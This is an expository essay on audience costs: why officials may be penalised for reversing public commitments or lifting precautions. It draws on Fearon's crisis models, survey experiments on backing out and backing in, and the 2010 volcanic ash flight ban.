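# Audience costs and why reversing a precautionary decision is punished

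## Audience costs and what it means to reverse a precaution

An audience cost is the support a decision-maker loses for departing from a public commitment, apart from any support lost because observers dislike the resulting policy. The idea comes from the study of international crises, where political scientists use it to explain why a government's public threat might be credible. It is also relevant to precautions, which are burdensome restrictions imposed before anyone knows whether a danger is real, as when a regulator suspends a drug, a manufacturer recalls a product, or an AI developer holds back a model. If the danger proves small, the sensible thing is to lift the restriction. But decision-makers who expect to be punished for lifting it have a reason to leave it in place, or never to impose it. It is a hypothesis that observers punish such reversals, and survey experiments have produced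 conflicting results on how large the penalty is and whether it exists at all.

In April 2010 ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over Europe, and the British authorities grounded commercial aircraft from 15 to 20 April. Aircraft manufacturers were then advising against any flight where there was a risk of ash, the House of Commons heard in a debate two months later (Parallel Parliament, *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate*, 2010). Flights stopped across much of the continent for eight days. An airline trade body put the industry's loss at £1.1 billion, according to *Five years on from the Ash Cloud Crisis, what's changed?* (2015), a recollection by NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control.

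Meanwhile, engineers inspected engines before and after test flights to look for a link between ash density and engine damage. According to the CAA, Britain's aviation safety regulator, five days of conference calls with hundreds of experts ended in a new system of ash zones. The British ban ended at 10 p.m. on the Tuesday. The next day, BBC News' *Ash cloud* (2010) reported that the transport secretary, Lord Adonis, denied that the airlines had forced him to lift the ban, and that both main opposition parties were calling for an inquiry. Centre for Aviation noted that Adonis also called international regulators "probably overcautious" on the same day that the prime minister was defending the closure.

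An observer could blame the authorities for several things, some more fairly than others. Blaming them for closing the airspace looks weak, given the manufacturers' advice. Blaming them for having no better rule ready looks stronger, because experts worked out a usable ash limit within days once they had to, and perhaps could have done so before the eruption. Whether it is fair to blame them for the reopening depends on whether the test results or the airlines' losses brought it about. An audience cost comes from a different complaint, which is simply that the government closed the airspace and then reopened it.

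### What counts as an audience cost

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) defines domestic audience costs as the political damage a leader suffers "simply for failing to carry out a public threat". This excludes support lost over the concession itself. A leader who gives up a disputed province loses support among people who wanted it, and would have lost that support even by giving it up quietly on the first day. The political scientist James Fearon, whose 1994 article started this literature, distinguished that loss from the costs a crisis adds, which include audience costs, the physical expense of the crisis and the risk of accidental war.

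For a precaution the separation takes more care, because the restriction does damage of its own. Passengers who spent a week stranded may resent the government whatever it said. The clean comparison holds the events fixed and varies only the words. Suppose a government closes the airspace for six days and reopens it after engine tests. In one version it announced at the start, "no flights until we have tested the engines"; in the other, "no flights while there is any ash in the sky". The closure, the bill and the final policy are identical. Then:

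audience cost = support after the lifting, without the contrary commitment − support after the same lifting, with it

The expense of getting crews and aircraft back into position and people's opinions about whether planes should be flying appear in both versions, so they cancel out. An official deciding whether to reopen will care about the whole penalty, or reversal cost, which includes any damage to their reputation for good judgement. The audience cost may be a small part of it.

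Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) sets three conditions: a domestic group must have the means and motive to punish the leader together, it must think backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible. The group need not be an electorate. Fearon's list of audiences includes kings, rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos, and an aviation regulator's audiences would presumably include ministers and airlines. Weeks needs the third condition because the risk of punishment can make a threat more credible to a foreign government only if that government can see the risk, whereas a penalty for lifting a precaution can deter an official even if no foreigner notices it.

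### Fearon's crisis model

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition. Two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each of them chooses to attack, to back down or to escalate, which includes just holding out. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, sets out the payoffs. If either state attacks before the other has quit, there is a war, and each state suffers a net loss of *w*. If one state backs down at time *t*, the other collects the prize, worth *v*, and the state that quit pays an audience cost of *a* × *t*. The longer the public confrontation has run, the more it costs to walk away. (The straight-line growth is a simplification. The argument needs only that the cost keeps rising.)

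If war would cost a state 10 and each day of confrontation adds 2 to the cost of backing down, then backing down on day three costs 6, and the state still prefers it to fighting. On day five the two costs are equal. After that, backing down costs more than fighting, so the state has locked itself in and will not back down.

Suppose the opponent has the same cost of war but a less demanding public, so that each day adds only 1 to its audience costs. It would reach its own point of no return on day ten. If both sides know all these numbers, the opponent knows that by day five it will face a state that cannot retreat, and that waiting until then would only increase the punishment for its own retreat. So it gives up at the start, and the state whose public punishes retreat more wins the prize without a fight.

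In Fearon's full model, neither side knows the other's cost of war. The audience cost of backing down grows with each day of confrontation, so a state that dreads war, and may therefore have to back down, tends to do so early. A state that is fairly willing to fight has less to fear from locking itself in. Staying in the crisis is therefore evidence of resolve in a way that a statement of determination is not if it carries no penalty for backing down. Fearon concludes that once a crisis has begun, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that publicly known military strength has no direct effect because both sides had already taken it into account when they entered the crisis.

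Özyurt changes one assumption and gets a less tidy answer. He lets each state suspect that the other is stubborn for reasons of its own and will never quit. A state that is bluffing then has to be indifferent between quitting now and waiting a moment longer. Waiting adds *a* per unit of time to its eventual bill. If the opponent quits in that moment, the bluffer gains the prize and also escapes the bill so far, a gain of *v* + *at*. The two balance when the opponent quits at the rate

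*a* / (*v* + *at*)

where *a* is the bluffer's own audience cost. So the state with the less demanding public is the one that quits at the higher rate, and if it is still there after a while, its opponent has more reason to think it really is stubborn. When the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or stubbornness is likely enough to begin with, this reputational effect wins and a more punishing public becomes a handicap.

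All of this assumes that the punishment happens, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that it happens much. They examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders mostly kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Publics cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and no public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. If the same holds for precautions, people who wanted to fly in April 2010 had little reason to punish anyone for letting them.

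### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a second article by Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. One is tying hands, which means creating a cost that the leader bears only if they fail to follow through, usually by making a public threat. The other is sinking costs, which means spending money up front that cannot be recovered, as when a government mobilises troops. In Fearon's analysis, leaders do not bluff with either method, and tying hands serves them better on average but carries a greater risk of war.

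A precaution combines sunk costs and tied hands. By the second day of a flight ban, the flights grounded on the first day are a sunk cost. The flights that will not leave tomorrow are closer to what Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls installment costs, which fall due later whatever the other side does. Quek points out that the sender may stop bearing some of these costs, so the promise to keep bearing them may itself need a tied-hands commitment. An official who wants a flight ban to look serious has this problem. Announcing that nothing will fly until the sky is clear makes the ban more convincing but also harder to lift. AI developers face the same trade-off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test and evaluate AI models among the ways of tying hands.

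### Four combinations and three kinds of reversal

The danger is either real or not, and the precaution is either taken or not:

| | Precaution taken | No precaution taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real** | Harm prevented or reduced, at the price of the restriction | Missed harm: nobody acted in time |
| **Danger absent, or too small to justify the restriction** | False alarm: the restriction bought nothing | Nothing lost |

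The decision-maker chooses whether to take a precaution (the column) without knowing whether the danger is real (the row). Lifting a precaution means ending it fully or in part, so it can happen only in the left-hand column. If the danger is real, lifting is right once the danger has passed and reckless before that. If the alarm was false, the earlier the precaution is lifted the better, but everyone also learns from the lifting that the alarm was false.

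The ash cloud does not fit clearly in either row, because dense ash is dangerous to an engine and thin ash may not be. The restrictions were also only partly lifted. When another Icelandic volcano erupted the following year, the zone rules still required airlines to make a safety case before flying through medium or high ash densities, according to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*.

Reversals also differ in their causes. An official may lift a precaution because of new evidence, which is how Adonis described the reopening. He said the turning point was the regulators' advice on how much ash was safe. Or the official may lift it under pressure, with the evidence no better than before. If the engine inspections had gone badly, an official following the evidence would have kept the ban, while one giving way to the airlines would have ended it anyway. Outsiders cannot observe what an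 official would have done in that case. A study reported by Breaking Travel News found that regulators became scapegoats, and that some observers saw the new ash limits as a shift from protecting passengers to protecting airlines. Even for the officials involved, the two causes can be hard to distinguish, because a costly ban is itself a strong reason to collect evidence faster.

Dropping a precautionary rule before it has ever applied is another kind of reversal. An AI developer might promise to withhold any model that passes a certain danger threshold, then delete the promise while its models are still below it. No restriction ends, so strictly speaking nothing is lifted, and the developer has no test result or false alarm to point to. Observers see only a broken promise and whatever reason the developer gives for breaking it, which makes this the closest of these reversals to the empty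 threat in Fearon's crisis.

### Where the parallel strains

In an international crisis, the penalty for backing down makes threats believable, and a believed threat may settle the dispute without a war. Most of what makes audience costs valuable in Fearon's model is missing when the danger is a cloud of ash or a side effect of a drug, because neither responds to a government's resolve.

A second difference probably matters more. A state in Fearon's model knows its own cost of war from the start, and that cost never changes. When the state backs down, it has learned about its opponent, and its public punishes it mostly for bluffing. Officials who impose a precaution don't yet know how dangerous the thing is, and the precaution gives them time to find out. If they lift it because of what they learned, the precaution has done its job, so a public that punishes every reversal punishes officials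 for learning.

There is still a case for some penalty. Unlike natural hazards, airlines and drug companies watch what regulators do, and a regulator who loses nothing by giving way to them can expect more pressure next time. Observers would do best to punish a regulator for lifting a precaution under pressure but not for lifting it on evidence, if they could tell the difference. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) traces audience costs to this kind of judgement: citizens punish leaders for policies they would not want if they knew what the leader knows. But citizens have to learn about a policy's quality from a government and an opposition with their own motives, or from media that may be noisy or biased. On this account, a justified lifting goes unpunished only if the evidence for it reaches citizens.

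The size of the penalty is not fixed either. In experiments on international threats, *Untying Hands* (2021) showed that the opposing state can reduce the public penalty for backing down, for instance by offering reassurance. Engine manufacturers may have done something similar for British ministers by agreeing to a new limit, though no experiment tested this. The commitment may also be conditional from the start. If an official announces a ban "until we have tested the engines", lifting it after the tests does not break the commitment.

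Where officials are penalized for lifting a precaution, the penalty should make them keep some precautions too long and fail to impose others that are needed. An official who has already imposed a precaution compares lifting it with keeping it. If reopening airspace brings an inquiry, while another week of closure brings only more of the same complaints, the official keeps the ban after the danger has passed. An official who has not yet acted compares imposing a precaution and later lifting it with never imposing one. If the first looks worse and the danger seems unlikely enough, the official may wait, and in some of those cases harm will occur that a precaution could have prevented.

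Officials can avoid being punished for reversing a precaution by never imposing it or by never lifting it, and both failures are hard to see from outside. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018), many researchers think audience costs cannot be measured because leaders who expected large costs would never back down, so nobody would observe the punishment. Similarly, if only a few officials have suffered for lifting a precaution, the penalty could be either very large or negligible.

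## How strongly people punish leaders who change course

Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for reversing themselves can avoid it by not reversing, but survey experiments remove that choice. Each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a short story about a crisis, then says whether they approve of how the leader handled it. The gap in approval between two versions that differ only in the leader's opening statement should be the audience cost.

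*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports the first experiment of this kind on audience costs. Respondents read about a foreign country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the American president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops if the attack continues, but sends none when it does. Approval was 16 points lower for the president who had made the threat, which suggests that respondents cared about more than whether their country went to war. In further versions, the president made a show of force or a limited attack before backing down. The penalty rose with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model assumes.

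That comparison shows that presidents are punished for empty threats. It doesn't show whether a president who has already made a threat would do better to carry it out, because fighting may be unpopular too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore measured approval after every possible end to a crisis, including war. An official who has already announced a precaution is in the same position and must choose between keeping the restriction and lifting it. The penalty for lifting it should deter the official only if it is larger than the penalty for keeping a restriction that nobody needs any more.

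### Backing out and backing in

Tomz's president promises to act and then doesn't, which political scientists call backing out. Lifting a precaution is the opposite kind of reversal, in which an authority says it will not allow something and later allows it. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested the military version, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They call this backing in. One of their examples is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but by the end of June was holding war councils to authorise an attack on Southern forces in Virginia.

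The study's 2,226 respondents were Americans recruited between June and August 2014 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read one of six versions of a story modelled on Tomz's. The table shows the share of each group who strongly or somewhat approved of how the president handled the situation.

| What the president said first | What the president did | New information cited | Respondents | Approved |
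|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | – | 369 | 51% |
| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Stayed out | No | 372 | 29% |
| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Stayed out | Yes | 378 | 65% |
| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Sent troops | – | 365 | 53% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | No | 372 | 41% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | Yes | 370 | 51% |

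Presidents who changed course without giving a reason lost approval whether the country stayed out or went in. When it stayed out, an earlier threat to go in lowered approval from 51% to 29%, a loss of 22 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 30). When it went in, an earlier promise to stay out lowered approval from 53% to 41%, a loss of 12 points (4 to 19). The intervals overlap slightly, but Levy and colleagues found the difference between the losses statistically significant.

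By the same figures, a president who has promised to stay out can expect 51% approval for keeping the promise and 41% for breaking it. One who has threatened to act can expect 53% for fighting and 29% for not fighting. Breaking the promise therefore lowers approval by about 10 points, and not carrying out the threat lowers it by about 24.

Reversals damaged perceived credibility as well as approval. People who read about either kind of reversal were over 30 points more likely than those who read about a consistent president to think that other countries would disbelieve American threats and promises in future. A regulator might likewise keep most of its public support after lifting a ban but find that people take its next announcement less seriously.

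Reopening airspace resembles backing in because the authorities first rule out the riskier course and then take it. It exposes passengers to whatever danger is left, much as backing in exposes soldiers. But the authorities also actively maintain a flight ban, day after day, against the airlines' wishes, so lifting it can look like a failure of nerve. In that case, the 22 points for backing out would be the better guide. Backing in is probably the closer parallel, because passengers judging a reopening will mostly want to know whether flying is safe. Still, the choice of parallel changes the estimated penalty by about ten points, and the experiment cannot show which one is right.

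### Why backing in might cost less

Levy and colleagues had no theory that predicted the gap between the two losses, but they suggest afterwards that respondents may supply a reason when the story gives none. Among people given no reason, those who had read about backing in were 8 points more likely to think the president had received new information. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a president losing their nerve for no good reason than going to war without one.

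This can probably explain only part of the 10-point gap between the two losses. Citing new information raised approval by at most 36 points in the experiment. If believing there was new information has the same effect, an extra 8% of people believing it would raise approval by about 3 points.

Levy and colleagues also suggest that the wording of the two announcements may have affected the results. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see when the president had failed to act on it. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and they think most people would have understood it to mean "at this time", so a president who went in later would not clearly have broken it. They propose testing this by comparing a plain "we will not intervene" with "under no circumstances will we ever intervene". If they are right, the penalty for lifting a precaution will depend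 heavily on how absolute the original announcement was, and an official who describes a suspension as temporary may face almost no penalty for ending it.

There is also a duller possibility, which is that people dislike both kinds of inconsistency equally and have other preferences besides. Suppose respondents take 17 points off for any broken commitment, add 7 for using force against this particular invader, and take 5 off for opening with a threat. Starting from the 51% who approved of staying out:

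- backing out: 51 − 5 − 17 = 29
- backing in: 51 + 7 − 17 = 41
- threatening and going in: 51 + 7 − 5 = 53

The account reproduces all three figures exactly. Three adjustments can always reproduce three figures, so the fit is no evidence for the account, but it does show that the asymmetry proves little. If the account is right, the 12-point loss understates how much people penalize a president for breaking a promise of restraint, because the president in the comparison group had opened with a threat they disliked.

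The respondents were younger than American adults as a whole (about 86% were under 44, compared with 44%), more often male (58% compared with 48%) and more likely to have a college degree (47% compared with 30%). Levy and colleagues repeated the analysis within subgroups such as men and women and found effects of similar size, though some were no longer statistically significant in the smaller samples. Respondents had also rated the president's first statement before reading on, which may have made any later change more jarring. A smaller follow-up survey left that question out and produced much the same results.

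A more serious limit for this report is that each story ends at the decision, so nobody learns whether the war went well. People who judge a lifted precaution often know what happened next.

### What a stated reason changes

In two of the six groups, respondents read that the president had changed course after receiving new information about whether involvement was in American interests, and that military experts agreed with the new policy. This raised approval of the president who backed out from 29% to 65%, which is 14 points higher than for the president who had stayed out all along (interval 7 to 21). Approval of the president who backed in rose less, from 41% to 51%. That was 2 points below approval of the president who had threatened to go in and did, but the interval ran from a 9-point loss to a 6-point gain, so there was no longer a clear penalty for backing in.

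Levy and colleagues took this treatment from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In that experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down from a threat after receiving new information, and 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments, a good reason removed the penalty for backing out. The evidence that the public rewards leaders for changing their minds is much weaker.

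The 14-point gain does not isolate the effect of reversing, because the two groups had different information. The group that gave 65% approval had read that experts opposed involvement, while the group that gave 51% approval to staying out had not. Perhaps the first group approved of a decision that experts endorsed, and would have approved more if the president had never made the threat. Testing this would require another group who read about a president who stayed out from the start and whose experts agreed, but Levy and colleagues gave new information only to the presidents who reversed. If approval in that missing group had been 80%, the reversal would still have lowered approval by 15 points. The results for backing in have the same problem. These results therefore do not show that a stated reason eliminates the audience cost in the strict sense, which requires comparing two leaders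 with the same information.

An official deciding whether to lift a precaution may not care about that distinction. Leaders who had a good reason for breaking the promise to stay out got 51% approval, the same as leaders who kept it. If precautions work the same way, an official with good evidence loses no approval by acting on it, whatever the underlying audience cost.

A follow-up survey tested the two parts of the reason separately. New intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty, and intelligence reduced it slightly more. The story presented both as facts, so respondents had no cause to doubt them. A real regulator has to convince people that the evidence is new and that it changed the decision. In 2010, Lord Adonis could cite engine tests and an agreed ash limit, but he still had to deny that the airlines had forced the decision.

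Even a vague reason for backing down seems to reduce the punishment. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition. The leader who made a threat and backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. The penalty shrank when Trump or Obama justified backing down as being "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

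The finding on party is reassuring for anyone who fears that people excuse reversals only by their own side, but the finding on justification is less reassuring. Any leader can say a reversal is "in America's interest" without giving evidence. If a similar phrase works for regulators, one who gave in to an airline or a drug company can escape punishment nearly as easily as one who waited for the test results. The best argument for punishing reversals is that it discourages giving in to pressure, but it does little to discourage this if a stock phrase can reduce the penalty.

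### Repeating the experiments

The penalty for backing down also appears outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated four well-known international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Their audience-cost experiment followed a 2016 study by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger. In every country, respondents rated a leader who made a threat and backed down lower than one who stayed out. On a seven-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.29 points in India to 0.91 in Germany, and averaged 0.66 across more than 14,000 people.

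The loss was about half as large in the new American sample (0.64 points) as in the original American study (1.36 points). The smaller figure deserves more weight because it comes from about 2,000 respondents, while the original comparison had 451. No respondents in the seven samples read about a leader who "backed in" by promising to stay out of a conflict and then entering it.

Backing in has been retested only in the United States. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the 2014 experiment, run in July and August 2021. The president again lost support for backing out, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who had promised to stay out and then went in than of one who had been consistent. The paper concludes that the literature may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that people punish it only at certain times and in certain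 contexts.

The two surveys may conflict less than they appear to. The 2014 interval included a loss as small as 4 points, and a new survey with groups of the same size would usually fail to detect a loss near that. If the 12-point loss shrank by half on repetition, as the American penalty for backing out did in the seven-country study, such a survey would also miss the remaining 6 points more often than not. A small penalty for backing in therefore fits both results, while a 12-point penalty is harder to reconcile with the second. Neither survey gives evidence that people punish backing in as heavily as backing out.

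In the closest experimental parallel, leaders who offer no explanation for changing course lose between nothing and about 12 points, and those who offer a good one show no clear loss. This counts against the claim that people punish reversals of caution. An official who expects a public outcry simply for lifting a restriction is probably too pessimistic, at least about the average member of the public. Ministers, journalists and regulated companies may react quite differently, but these surveys did not cover them.

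### The objection from history

Snyder and Borghard, who found hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945, would doubt even the penalty for backing out, because they argue that experiments put people in a situation that seldom occurs. They cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and leave the time, place and manner open. If they later chose not to act, they could use the excuse that the opponent had not done quite what the threat covered, or had conceded something else in return.

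In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard found audience costs, the public already favoured a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat. When such a public turns on a leader who backs down, it is hard to tell whether people are angry about the broken commitment or about the failure to fight. Experiments like Tomz's depend on separating these two complaints, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that researchers can do so.

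People's own explanations support Tomz's view. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of Tomz's respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. But the seven-country study provides a better test because it also includes a leader who makes a threat and carries it out. The approval lost by backing out can therefore be split into two parts. The first is the difference between staying out and threatening then fighting, which shows what people think of getting involved at all. The second is the difference between threatening then fighting and threatening but not fighting.

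| | From staying out to threatening and fighting | From fighting to backing out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |

The total penalty for backing out was similar in Nigeria and Israel, but the reasons for it were very different. Nigerians strongly approved of a leader who threatened and fought, and gave lower ratings to one who threatened and then failed to fight. Israelis mostly objected to getting involved. Individuals showed a similar split, with hawkish respondents rewarding the leader who threatened and fought and dovish ones punishing that leader, but hawkishness made little difference to the total penalty for backing out. So doves in these surveys do punish empty threats, which Snyder and Borghard never saw a dovish public do in a real crisis, though much of that punishment seems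 to be for the threat itself.

On this point, the experiments partly support their critics. A leader who backs out loses support, but much of the loss comes from people's views about fighting, and those views change. In the original American study, respondents rated a leader who threatened and fought 0.56 points lower than one who stayed out. In the new American sample, they rated the leader who fought higher, and Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect the war in Ukraine had made involvement more popular.

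Lifting a precaution could easily produce the same pattern. People who never wanted the flight ban blame the government for imposing it, and people who are still worried about ash blame the government for ending it. The government loses support from both groups, even though nobody objects to the change of course itself. In a survey that compared a lifted ban with no ban, the combined loss would look like punishment for the reversal.

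The experimenters respond to the historical record by arguing that leaders who foresee a large penalty will avoid incurring it. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but say they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy, not because they fear looking inconsistent. Either motive would produce the same archival evidence.

The public also has to notice a reversal before it can punish one. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one people cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Survey respondents see the promise and the reversal within a minute of each other, but outside the survey many people will have missed one or the other. Many people may therefore be willing to punish a leader even if actual punishment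 is rare, and the experimental figures are best read as what a leader would lose if everyone were paying attention.

Snyder and Borghard give four reasons why audience costs are rare, and two of them, vague threats and the public's greater interest in policy, are also relevant to precautions. Regulators find it harder to be vague than presidents do. A president can warn of grave consequences, but airspace is either open or closed, and a formal order to suspend a drug must name the drug. Officials can be vague only about how long the restriction will last and what would end it, so it is harder for them to pretend afterwards that nothing has changed.

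The point about policy probably applies more strongly here. Casler and Clark make a similar argument about tariffs in *Trade Rage*. They note that threats of general economic sanctions produce audience costs, but tariffs have clear economic consequences at home and leave the average citizen worse off, so they expect people to put their own finances ahead of a president's consistency. A flight ban also affects people directly, and a stranded passenger who can finally go home is unlikely to mind much that the minister said something different last week. The argument is weaker when a restriction burdens a few people and reassures everyone else. If a regulator lets one manufacturer's product back on sale, most people gain nothing they will notice, so they may judge the regulator only on the change of mind.

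## What a reversal tells observers about the decision-maker

A regulator who lifts a ban can lose support for two reasons. People may simply dislike the change of mind, and the support lost that way is an inconsistency cost. Or they may conclude that someone who banned a harmless thing is not very good at the job, and that loss is an incompetence cost. The difference affects what an official can do about the loss. A conditional announcement, such as a flight ban "until we have tested the engines", protects the official from seeming inconsistent, but not from seeming incompetent if the tests show that the ban was pointless.

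The usual experiment compares a leader who stays out of a dispute with one who threatens and backs down, so it cannot separate complaints about inconsistency, incompetence and the threat itself, as Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) note in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. They still used this comparison because they wanted to know whether people in the threatened country expect the leader to be punished. They asked 1,404 Americans to predict how another country's public would rate its leader after a dispute over an American military base. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat, with no clear difference between elected leaders and dictators. This figure measures how many people predicted approval, so it can't be compared with the 16 or 22 points by which approval itself fell in earlier experiments. The result does suggest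 that the penalty is common knowledge, which matters because a penalty can deter an official only if the official expects it.

### Inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence

In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) tried to separate inconsistency from what they call a belligerence cost, the support a leader loses for threatening force in the first place. This is the original American study that Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated. The leader who threatened force and then fought was belligerent but consistent, and lost 0.56 points, while the leader who backed out lost 1.36. If the 0.56 points were lost because of belligerence, inconsistency accounts for only the other 0.80, about three fifths of the apparent audience cost. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

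The correction can also go in the opposite direction, as it did in the newer American sample, where people preferred the leader who fought to the one who stayed out. In both samples, the gap between fighting and backing out still reflects people's views of the fighting itself as well as their reaction to inconsistency.

Resentment at the restriction is a precaution's version of the belligerence cost. Casler and Clark found that Americans punished a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down. If people feel the same way about a flight ban, most of the damage to the minister comes when the ban starts, and lifting it may win back some support.

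Neither of these complaints is about ability. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that people mostly judge ability, or at least success. In their account, approval falls because the leader failed to achieve the outcome people preferred, and they find that this incompetence cost is the larger component of the audience cost. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, puts the drop in approval due to incompetence at 28% and describes it as far larger than the drop due to inconsistency.

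Nomikos and Sambanis point out that the standard story doesn't tell respondents why the president backed down or whether sending troops would have worked. Respondents have to guess, and their guess may differ from the one they would make about a president who stayed out from the start. Nomikos and Sambanis therefore randomly varied whether respondents were told that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success looked likely, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out, and the extra disapproval for having first made a threat shrank. Because the audience cost changed with the military forecast, it can't be a fixed penalty for breaking one's word.

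They also ran what they call a placebo test, in which some respondents read about an American president and others about the leader of a named foreign country. If people punish empty threats because such threats damage their own country's reputation, Americans should not mind when a foreign leader makes one, but they did. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, almost entirely because Americans approved less of foreign leaders who stayed out, not because they were more forgiving of those who backed down. Nomikos offers this finding as a reason to doubt audience cost theory, but it also removes a reason for thinking that the penalty belongs only to foreign policy. A regulator who readmits a drug could face it too, since people can apparently disapprove of a reversal that doesn't affect their country's reputation.

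Nomikos, though, defines competence as the ability to achieve the outcome that the audience prefers or expects, so the 28% does not measure how far people lower their opinion of a leader's skill. A leader who correctly sees that the preferred outcome is out of reach counts as incompetent on this definition. Snyder and Borghard would probably attribute much of the same loss to disagreement about policy. The study is good evidence that inconsistency is the smaller part of the penalty, but weaker evidence about what makes up the rest.

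Acharya and Grillo, in *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, offer an explanation based on voters' expectations rather than the leader's skill or consistency. In their model, voters compare what they get with what they expected. A leader who starts a confrontation may raise hopes of winning something, and backing down then disappoints people who would have been content without the confrontation. Depending on what voters expected, backing down can reduce or increase the leader's support. A precaution often lowers expectations, so under this theory reversing it can please people. For example, passengers who expected to be grounded for a fortnight may be grateful if flights resume after six days.

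### How a correct lifting lowers a regulator's standing

A regulator can incur an incompetence cost even when observers are rational and bear it no ill will. An observer can agree that lifting a precaution was right and still think less of the regulator afterwards.

Suppose half of regulators are competent and half are ordinary, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. The danger is real in 20% of cases, and both kinds of regulator catch 90% of real dangers. When there is no danger, competent regulators raise a false alarm 5% of the time and ordinary ones 25% of the time. The table follows 1,000 cases handled by each kind. The last column shows the probability an observer should assign to the regulator being competent, which is the number of cases in the row handled by competent regulators divided by the row total.

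| What observers know | Competent | Ordinary | Belief that the regulator is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution taken | 780 | 620 | 0.56 |
| Precaution taken, danger still uncertain | 220 | 380 | 0.37 |
| Precaution taken, danger confirmed | 180 | 180 | 0.50 |
| Precaution lifted as unnecessary | 40 | 200 | 0.17 |

Lifting the precaution was the right decision in all 240 cases in the bottom row, and the example assumes that both kinds of regulator do it equally readily. Observers' confidence in the regulator falls only because lifting shows that the precaution was a false alarm, and most false alarms come from ordinary regulators. It would fall just as far if the regulator had never made a public statement, so this loss is part of the reversal cost but not of the audience cost in the strict sense.

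Given these beliefs, a regulator who cared only about seeming competent would never take a precaution. Before the outcome is known, observers put the probability that a regulator is competent at 0.56 if the regulator does nothing and 0.37 if the regulator acts. Learning the outcome never puts the one who acted ahead. Both kinds of regulator miss 20 of their 200 real dangers, so a missed harm isn't evidence about competence and leaves the probability at 0.50. This is the lowest it can be for a regulator who did nothing and the highest it can be for one who took a precaution.

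A regulator can also gain by refusing to lift a precaution. If a regulator privately learns that the danger is absent and lifts the precaution, observers' belief about the regulator falls to 0.17. If the regulator says that the matter is still under review, it stays at 0.37. The gain is larger when observers expect regulators to lift precautions promptly after false alarms, because a precaution that stays in place then looks like a response to a real danger and the belief rises towards 0.50. A dishonest regulator therefore gains more by holding on when other regulators are more honest, at least until somebody else establishes that the danger was never there.

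### When silence can be found out

The case for silence assumed that both kinds of regulator are equally good at spotting real dangers, which is not very plausible. If ordinary regulators catch only 60% of them, they miss 80 of the 200 real dangers that each kind faces, while competent regulators miss 20. When a missed harm comes to light, the belief that the regulator is competent falls to 0.20, because competent regulators account for only 20 of the 100 misses. A confirmed danger now counts in favour of the regulator who acted, putting that belief at 0.60, because competent regulators catch 180 dangers and ordinary ones 120.

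| | Danger turns out to be real | Danger turns out to be absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Precaution taken** | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| **No precaution taken** | 0.20 | 0.56 |

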